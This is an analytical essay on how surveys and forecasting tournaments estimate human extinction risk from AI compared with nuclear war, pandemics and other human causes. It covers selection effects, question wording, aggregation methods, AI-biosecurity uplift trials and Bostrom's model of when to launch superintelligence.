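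### Who becomes an expert

People who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists can be more alarmed than other people even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students think AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity, and the other 900 think the chance is 0.1%. If 20 of the worried students and nine of the others go on to specialise in AI risk, the median estimate among the specialists will be 20%, compared with 0.1% among all the students.

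In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after Soares spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before the talk was 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The questions differed slightly, since Soares's audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But before the talk, people who already knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew little, so the high figure probably reflects who chose to attend.

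Selection can also lower an estimate. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may decide not to build it, and Kestin and Soares suggest that such career choices could leave AI researchers less worried than they should be. Superforecasters are also a selected group, and people who expect little to change may do better on the short-term questions used to select them. None of this shows that specialists are wrong, since some may have entered the field because they found the evidence alarming.

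Selection distorts the comparison between AI and human causes if it is stronger in one field than in another. It may well be stronger in AI safety, a young field that grew up around the fear of catastrophe, than in nuclear policy, which people enter for many reasons, including an interest in diplomacy, physics or military history. If so, the tournament's estimates from specialists on their own subjects make AI look worse than they should. Asking each group about the other's subject would reduce this bias, since few people become nuclear specialists because they fear AI. It would not remove the bias, because people who fear one of these dangers tend to fear the other too.

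## How much do the numbers depend on how the question is put?

Estimates of extinction risk depend on who is asked, but similar people also give different estimates when the question is put differently. The most extreme example comes from the public surveys that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", beside examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of about 750,000.

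Accounts of the experiment differ on what people were estimating. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the question as being about the risk from AI, while others describe it as being about the risk of extinction from all causes. The second seems more likely, because the public's median for extinction from AI was only 2%. If so, the experiment shows how unstable the public's estimates are, but not whether the wording would change how AI ranks against nuclear war.

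### The scale or the examples?

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested that the scale may affect the answers. In everyday life, percentages usually describe fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, while "1 in X" describes unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. A person who means "possible, but very unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. One commenter added that 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are equal.

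The other explanation is that the examples pulled the answers down. Someone who has just read the odds of being killed by lightning has a very small number in mind and may give a similar one.

The experiment changed the scale and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. One commenter proposed a test in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and others would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance that a die lands on five. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the scale would be.

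Nobody seems to have published a test of the same effect on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, thought it would be smaller for both, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a lot. If the effect divides the public's answers by 750,000, one a thousand times smaller would divide the experts' answers by 750, turning the AI experts' 3% into 0.004%.

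Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the group asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The form of the answer mattered too. Researchers who named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of mastering every task gave dates about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

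### When the scale hides a difference

A percentage scale can also distort the comparison between two risks. Suppose someone thinks nuclear war has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity and AI has a 1 in 500 chance. She believes AI is 20 times as dangerous. But if she avoids decimals and rounds both answers up to 1%, she will appear to think the risks are equal.

Something like this may have happened in the tournament's survey of the public. The median answer was the same for extinction from AI and from nuclear weapons, at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The superforecasters, who were willing to give answers like 0.074%, put the AI risk at five times the nuclear one.

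Other surveys found a large difference in the opposite direction. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked members of the public to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. In a YouGov poll the same year, 70% thought nuclear war was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of extinction. If everyone gave nuclear war a 2% chance and AI 1.9%, nuclear war would get every vote in the first kind of poll, even though people rated the two risks almost equally. The polls suggest that nuclear war comes to mind more readily than AI when people think about the end of humanity, but they do not show that the public thinks it is ten times as likely.

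### Three wordings for AI researchers

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher in its 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Event to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
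| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third median should not be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, with about 150 people answering each. In 2023, when the groups were larger, the gap between the two means was also bigger than chance would usually produce.

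The question about control describes how the disaster would happen, which may make it easier to imagine. The general question leaves respondents to think of the possible ways themselves, and they may forget some. This is close to the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008. The question about control is also ambiguous, so some respondents may have assumed that people had already lost control and estimated only the chance that disaster would follow, which would give a higher figure.

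The difference between the medians also exaggerates the difference in opinion. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their answers. The mean for the question about control is only about a fifth higher than for the general question.

A fourth question, which gave a lower mean, asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better than people. They then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. They gave the extremely bad outcomes 9% on average, though the median was again 5%. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the estimate. Perhaps it fell because respondents also had to consider good outcomes and assign them some probability. In their journal article on the results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report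 that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The next edition appeared in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This again looks more like a modest change in opinion than a doubling of concern. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

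The researchers also rated how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years. About 70% thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. On this question, harm that people do with AI ranked above harm that AI does by itself. But the question doesn't separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. Someone could worry greatly about terrorists with a new virus and still think they have no chance of killing everyone.

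AI Impacts did not ask for the chance of extinction from nuclear war, so its surveys can't be used to rank that risk against AI. The researchers' 10% can't be compared directly with the nuclear experts' 0.55% from the tournament, because only the 10% includes disempowerment.

### Five people and three answers

Anyone who wants to report one number for a group also has to combine the individual answers, and the method can decide which risk comes first. Suppose five people give the following estimates of the chance of extinction this century:

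| Invented respondent | Risk from AI | Risk from humans |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Third | 1% | 1.5% |
| Fourth | 5% | 2% |
| Fifth | 40% | 2% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1.5%** |
| **Mean** | **9.2%** | **1.3%** |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | **0.8%** | **1.1%** |

The median estimate of the risk is higher for humans than for AI, but the mean is seven times as high for AI as for humans, almost entirely because of the fifth person, whose answer of 40% makes up 87% of the AI total.

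The last row uses a method common among forecasters. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root because there are five people, and turns the result back into a probability. For AI:

odds = (0.0001 × 0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.667)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0081

which is a probability of about 0.8%. This method counts ratios instead of differences, so an answer ten times as high as the others has about as much influence as one ten times as low.

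Each method can give a misleading result. If the fifth person said 80% instead of 40%, the mean for AI would rise to 17%, but the median would not change. If the first person said one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the geometric mean would fall to a tenth of its value, while the mean and the median would stay almost the same. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

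The choice depends partly on what the number is for. A government that considers each of the five estimates equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one in five chance that the 40% is correct is a serious danger even if the other four estimates are tiny. The median better describes what a typical member of the group thinks, but it ignores how far apart the others are, so it would be the same if the fifth person had said 6%. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if very high and very low answers are equally likely to be mistakes. That seems doubtful when some people choose a tiny number only to show they find the idea silly.

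### How unstable is an average?

In the invented group, the mean depends mostly on one person. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, found in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) that this is a common problem when experts estimate quantities. He used 40 panels with 698 experts and about 10,000 forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known. He divided the size of each forecast's error by the true value. The average error never stabilised as he added more forecasts, because every so often a new one was so far off that it raised the whole average.

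Statisticians call a distribution with this property "fat-tailed". Cooke illustrates it with a thousand random numbers between 0 and 1, whose average soon settles near a half. But if one divides 1 by each number and averages the results, the average keeps jumping, because occasionally a number very close to zero produces an enormous result. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* finds fat tails in 73 other collections of estimates and forecasts, which together contain more than 169,000 answers.

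Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that nobody should average single-number forecasts of this kind, and that adding experts makes the average worse. He recommends asking each expert for a range of possible values with probabilities, and combining those. In the 49 panels in his earlier paper, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,500 times the true value. Combining their full distributions with equal weight and taking the median reduced the error to about four times the true value.

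This is a good reason to distrust averages of quantities such as the number of deaths in a war or the yearly rate of pandemics. It applies less directly to the chance of extinction, which can't be higher than 100%. One pessimist among a thousand people can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the mean, so the mean is stable in a large enough group. A probability for a yes-or-no event already expresses the expert's uncertainty about it, so combining such forecasts with equal weight, as Cooke does with distributions, means averaging the probabilities. Group size is still a problem, because only 29 AI experts in the tournament forecast extinction from AI, and a single answer of 90% in a group that small adds about three percentage points to the mean.

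### The tournament's individual answers

The individual forecasts the Institute published from its tournament are at least as spread out as the invented ones. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts' estimates were between one in a thousand and near certainty.

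People disagree more about the risk from AI than about the risk from nuclear weapons, as one might expect when a danger has no historical record. After zeros and the highest and lowest 5% of all participants are excluded, the highest estimate of yearly risk from AI was about 490,000 times the lowest, compared with about 5,800 times for nuclear weapons.

The next table shows the combined answers of about 160 participants under each method, again excluding zeros, with every forecast treated as a constant yearly risk.

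| Yearly risk of extinction | AI | Nuclear weapons | All causes | AI's share of all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 0.029% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 0.014% | 40% |
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 0.17% | 73% |

AI ranks above nuclear weapons by all three methods. Its lead is about ten to one by medians and six to one by the other two. Using means reduces the lead because a few participants gave very high answers for nuclear weapons as well as for AI, and these raise the nuclear mean further above its median, in relative terms, than they raise the AI mean.

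The claim that AI is more dangerous than everything else put together is less secure. It is true by means, where AI has almost three-quarters of the total, and false by medians and geometric means, where it has less than half. The invented reversal therefore has a real counterpart, although "everything else" here includes natural causes as well as human ones. (The shares are approximate, since not everyone answered every question.)

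Ten participants gave nuclear weapons a zero chance of causing extinction, and seven said the same of AI. Leaving out zeros raises the means by only a few per cent, slightly more for nuclear weapons than for AI, but including them would make every geometric mean in the table zero. It is hard to know how seriously to take these answers, because a zero may mean that someone considers the event impossible or only that the true figure seemed too small to write down.

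### Distortions that favour one side

A change of scale doesn't affect the comparison if it divides every estimate by the same number. If the superforecasters had answered in the form "1 in X" and each estimate had been a thousandth as large, they would still have rated extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. But the public's answers in percentages suggest that the effect may be uneven, because rounding up increases the smaller risk by a larger proportion.

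Rounding up also makes AI look less risky relative to humans when a questionnaire lists human causes separately. Someone who never writes less than 1% will give nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and nanotechnology at least 1% each. That minimum alone brings the human total to almost 4%, while AI, which has only one line, may get 1%.

When a questionnaire lists AI on one line and splits the human causes across several, AI looks safer only because it has fewer lines. Splitting AI into several kinds of disaster and putting all the human causes on one line would make humans look safer instead.

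Adding "or disempowerment" to the outcome mainly raises the estimated risk from AI, because it also counts takeovers that people survive. Naming a mechanism, as AI Impacts did with loss of control, can inflate the estimate for whichever risk is described in more detail. A comparison would therefore need to describe both risks in about the same detail.

Seeing other people's estimates beforehand can also affect the ranking. The tournament's organisers gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. Ord's table, the best known at the time, put the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. If participants moved at all towards estimates like his, some of AI's lead in the tournament came from those estimates rather than their own judgement.

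## Does AI raise or lower the risk that humans pose to themselves?

The surveys described so far ask about AI and nuclear war in separate questions, but the two risks aren't independent, because extinction can happen only once. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2040 can't also give nuclear war much chance of doing so by 2100, however dangerous she thinks the weapons are, because it would have to happen before 2040. AI may also make humans more likely to destroy themselves, or help protect them from doing so.

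### Lasting risks and one-off risks

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so it adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The arrival of very capable AI is the usual example.

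Most natural dangers are state risks, but so is nuclear war, since people could start one in any year the weapons exist. Engineered pandemics would be another if many people became able to make the pathogens. AI is mainly a step risk for those who think people will either lose control of the first very capable systems or keep it for good. But AI may also pose a lasting risk. The LEAP panel's experts still saw some risk from AI after 2050, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that AI may arrive through many small advances instead of a single launch.

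Waiting always adds to a state risk, but it does not by itself add to a step risk and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

### A worked example

In this invented example, people have a 0.05% chance of destroying themselves each year. AI arrives after 15 years and brings a single 5% risk of extinction. If humanity survives that, AI cuts the yearly human risk to a tenth for the remaining 85 years. Each cause can act only if nothing has ended humanity before it:

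humans, before AI: 1 − 0.9995^15 ≈ 0.747%

AI: 99.253% × 5% ≈ 4.963%

humans, after AI: 99.253% × 95% × (1 − 0.99995^85) ≈ 0.400%

Humans therefore account for about 1.1% and AI for about 5.0%. The next table compares this case with a century without AI, and with centuries in which AI leaves the yearly human risk unchanged or doubles it.

| Case | Humans | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.9% | – | 4.9% |
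| AI cuts the yearly human risk to a tenth | 1.1% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| AI leaves it unchanged | 4.7% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| AI doubles it | 8.4% | 5.0% | 13.4% |

(Totals may differ from the sum of the rounded figures.)

The AI risk is the same in the last three rows, but it is more than four times the human risk in one of them and well below it in another. So two people can agree about how likely AI is to kill everyone and still rank the risks differently, because they disagree about how AI will change the human risk.

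Even if AI leaves the yearly human risk unchanged, the chance that humans cause extinction over the century falls slightly, from 4.9% to 4.7%, because in some futures AI kills everyone first. The effect grows with the risk from AI. If AI posed a 50% risk instead of 5%, the chance that humans cause extinction would fall to 2.8%.

If AI doubles the yearly risk from humans, 3.8 percentage points of the human total exist only because of AI. The "not without AI" rule would count those points as AI risk, making AI the greater risk at 8.7%, compared with 4.7% for humans.

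Whether AI makes humanity safer depends on the total risk from humans and AI together. Even when AI removes three-quarters of the human risk, the total over the century rises from 4.9% to 6.1%, because AI adds risk of its own. For the total to fall, AI's own risk would have to be below about 3.8%. AI is more likely to lower the total when the human risk without it is higher. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the same AI would lower the total from 9.5% to 7.2%.

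### Does AI make biological attacks more likely?

Researchers have studied AI's effect on the risk of human-caused epidemics more closely than its effect on nuclear war. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most of them did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

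In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median answer was still 0.3%. It would therefore be too quick to conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year. The comparison is loose because these were different people, but it suggests that a high test score seems more alarming when people imagine it than after it has happened.

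Answering questions about virology is also different from doing the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus.

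Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference, but with so few successes, the result is also compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a sign of a small benefit. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

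AI models did much better on tests than at helping novices in the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the barrier that Brent and McKelvey think is overrated. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, as *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the participants' conversations with them. The paper also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial may already understate how much help a novice can get.

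The benefit was much larger on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the laboratory. After they learned the result, their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise the estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They did not expect such a result soon, since their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

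### From outbreaks to extinction

All these forecasts are about epidemics that almost everyone would survive. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 more deaths a year on average. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or one person in 6,000 worldwide.

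A pathogen that killed everyone would have to be far worse than influenza, and novices are unlikely to design one, so AI's effect on what experts can do is more relevant. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now run some biological design software by themselves, which lets an expert try many more designs. The laboratory trial did not measure this kind of help.

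If AI did make extinction from engineered pathogens five times as likely, the effect on the ranking would depend on whose forecasts are used. The 2022 tournament's biological experts gave such extinction a 1% chance by 2100. Five times that is 5%, more than the 3% that AI experts gave to extinction from AI. The superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, still far below their 0.38% for AI. The biological experts may already have allowed for AI's effect, in which case multiplying their figure by five counts it twice. Williams suggests that some of them may even have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen itself.

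For AI to raise the risk, people who want to do harm must also have access to it. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' AI models, including to design explosive devices. This shows that armed groups will use AI if they can, but not that it would enable them to make a virus.

### AI and nuclear stability

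Nuclear war can't be studied by experiment, so the evidence here consists mostly of arguments and historical comparisons. Besides the pressures of a race, Rendall and colleagues worry that a country's leaders might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak they were, because an enemy had secretly broken into their military computers. Adversaries might also trick an AI that advised on launch decisions, or the AI might miss things that people grasp easily. The political scientist Kenneth Payne thinks that an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

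Rendall and his co-authors also describe how AI could make war less likely. It might be less prone than leaders to fear, anger and misreading an opponent. Governments could use it to monitor arms agreements, and perhaps to make promises they could not later break. Several governments have also pledged that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

For these reasons, AI could raise or lower the risk, but it is unclear by how much. The dangers look more immediate, because a race between states could bring them about before AI was good enough to provide the benefits. Even if AI greatly changed the chance of war, it might change the chance of extinction only slightly. If nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity this century, doubling that chance would add 0.1 percentage points. Doubling the superforecasters' 4% estimate for global catastrophe would add four points.

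### Could AI make people safer?

Much of the knowledge that helps people make biological weapons also helps them make vaccines, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times. The British government has founded an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on new vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million. Researchers at the Belfer Center propose AI systems that would spot outbreaks early and detect when someone splits a suspicious order for DNA into harmless-looking parts. Radical Numerics says its AI can already identify both natural and engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

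The case so far rests on funding, proposals and one company's claim about its own product, none of which measures how many deaths AI would prevent in a real epidemic. The evidence for safeguards on AI itself is more specific, but it is also only a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. They lowered this estimate to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

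The 2022 tournament gives some evidence about whether people expect defences to catch up. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists the median forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They imply roughly these chances per year:

| Forecasters | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
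| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

Both groups expected the danger to grow at first. The superforecasters' figures then hardly fall, while the experts' fall to a seventh of their peak, perhaps because the experts expected medicine and surveillance to overtake the attackers. The forecasts cover technology in general, so they don't show how much of either change was due to AI.

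The risk depends heavily on whether dangers arrive before defences. Clancy describes a philanthropist who speeds up biology and so gives terrorists new weapons a few years before AI provides the defence. Bostrom expects something similar from AI that is close to human level, which could suddenly spread biological weapons or set off a war, whereas new medicines need long clinical trials. In the worked example, if AI made people five times as dangerous during the ten years before its full arrival, and only then cut the yearly risk to a tenth of its original level, humans would account for 3.1% of the century's risk instead of 1.1%.

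The largest benefits Bostrom hopes for, such as advice that prevents wars and quick defences against any new pathogen, would come from a superintelligence that people had made safe, so humanity would first have to survive creating it.

### Is it dangerous to do without AI?

If people are a danger to themselves in every year without AI, refusing to build it is also a risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. Without AI, 170,000 people die every day, and the risk of extinction from other technologies seems likely to grow. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, since a player would be safe if he put the gun down.

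He starts with a simple model. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would lengthen the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If AI added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

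Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk from an immediate launch, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. Then the formula recommends waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, about eight months if it starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%.

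Almost all the reason to hurry comes from old age and disease, because an ordinary death rate of one in 40 a year is 50 times the yearly extinction risk in the worked example. Replacing the death rates in the formula with the example's yearly extinction risks, 0.05% before AI and 0.005% after, gives the wait that maximises how long humanity can expect to survive. With a starting AI risk of 5%, that wait is 23 years, by which time the AI risk would be about 0.4%. If people were ten times as dangerous to themselves both before and after AI, the wait would be only two years. But the risk before AI would then be 0.5% a year, or 39% over a century, far above the roughly 9% that Ord gives to all human causes apart from AI.

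Bostrom's model therefore supports an early launch for the sake of people now alive, but gives little support to the claim that AI would lower the risk of extinction. He acknowledges that he considers only existing people. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside and may never do it.

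In 2014 Nick Bostrom thought the risks of waiting to build superintelligent AI were small compared with the risk of building it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book *Superintelligence*. The discussion raises the "Great Filter", whatever has prevented other civilisations from spreading visibly through space, as a reason for doubt. If the filter is a disaster that usually strikes at about our stage, AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that killed its makers might itself spread through space. The risk of humans destroying themselves in other ways would then look greater. But the filter may lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins.

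Clancy takes another argument for speed from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth might shorten a dangerous period, even if it made each year riskier. A risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years adds up to 4.9%, while 0.2% a year for 20 years adds up to 3.9%. The argument works for lasting risks but is less convincing for the arrival of AI, because reaching a dangerous step sooner does not make it less dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) therefore treats the risk from such steps, called transition risk, separately.

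### Replies to the case for hurrying

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about. This is the most important objection for a comparison of extinction risks, because extinction would prevent all later lives as well as ending present ones. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a very long life. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an objection to letting a few companies decide that would apply even if Bostrom's arithmetic were right.

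In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would choose. If the risk of extinction from AI can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer to do without AI. Extra wealth is worth less to people the richer they are, so even enormous growth may not make up for a small chance of losing everything. The result changes only if the benefit of more wealth can grow without limit. In Bostrom's analysis, the main gain from AI is extra years of life instead of wealth. He finds that giving later years less value only moderately lengthens the ideal wait for AI.

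Bostrom would have companies move quickly until very capable AI exists and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, because researchers can learn most from the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or expose people to dangerous but less capable AI for longer.

If AI would cut the human risk to a tenth, as in the worked example, each year of delay adds about 0.04 percentage points of human risk. Delay still lowers the total risk if each year of it reduces the 5% risk from AI by 1% of its value, or 0.05 percentage points. If AI would instead double the human risk, delay would make the century safer even if nobody used the time to improve AI.

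## Can estimates this uncertain be ranked?

The example in the previous section assumed a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and a 0.05% chance each year that people do, though nobody knows either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it.

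Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes the people who lose by this a reason they could accept. A forecaster could supply that reason by pointing to similar past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI. What this means for the ranking depends on whether they also fail for nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

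### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. It is harder to say which past events resemble a country leaving the euro, and harder still to say which resemble extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

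Nuclear war and engineered pathogens have never caused human extinction either, so the chance that they will can't be estimated from past cases. Records of false alarms, near misses and natural epidemics do help in estimating the earlier steps, but even good records don't guarantee agreement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the chance that an accident in influenza research would start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory made the ferret strain of bird flu, used the same model, and his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020).

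Theory is a good basis for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Theory covers only part of the risk from nuclear war. Physics helps researchers estimate how soot would affect sunlight, but not whether a president will launch. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain, but this doesn't address whether people could control it. AI risk estimates therefore have less theory behind them than nuclear ones. The human causes as a group don't obviously have more theory behind them than AI does, because more than half of the human risk in Ord's table comes from unforeseen and miscellaneous threats, which no theory covers.

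The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The forecasters' written explanations contained much the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer. Forecasts of extinction from nuclear weapons varied less, but they also depended on guesses about who would survive.

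A track record might show whose judgement to trust, if it covered the right kind of events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because they come from comparing overall scores on different sets of events, most of them not rare. Checking only the 1% forecasts is much quicker. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her forecasts were probably too high, since accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The main obstacle is that nobody has 300 events that resemble human extinction, whether by AI or by war.

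Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the risk from AI, such as the overrepresentation of worried people among them, and deliberately leave out reasons why they may understate it. They argue that those who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. This may be a fair rule for making laws, but it doesn't work for ranking risks, because correcting only the AI estimates for exaggeration lowers AI's rank regardless of how dangerous AI is.

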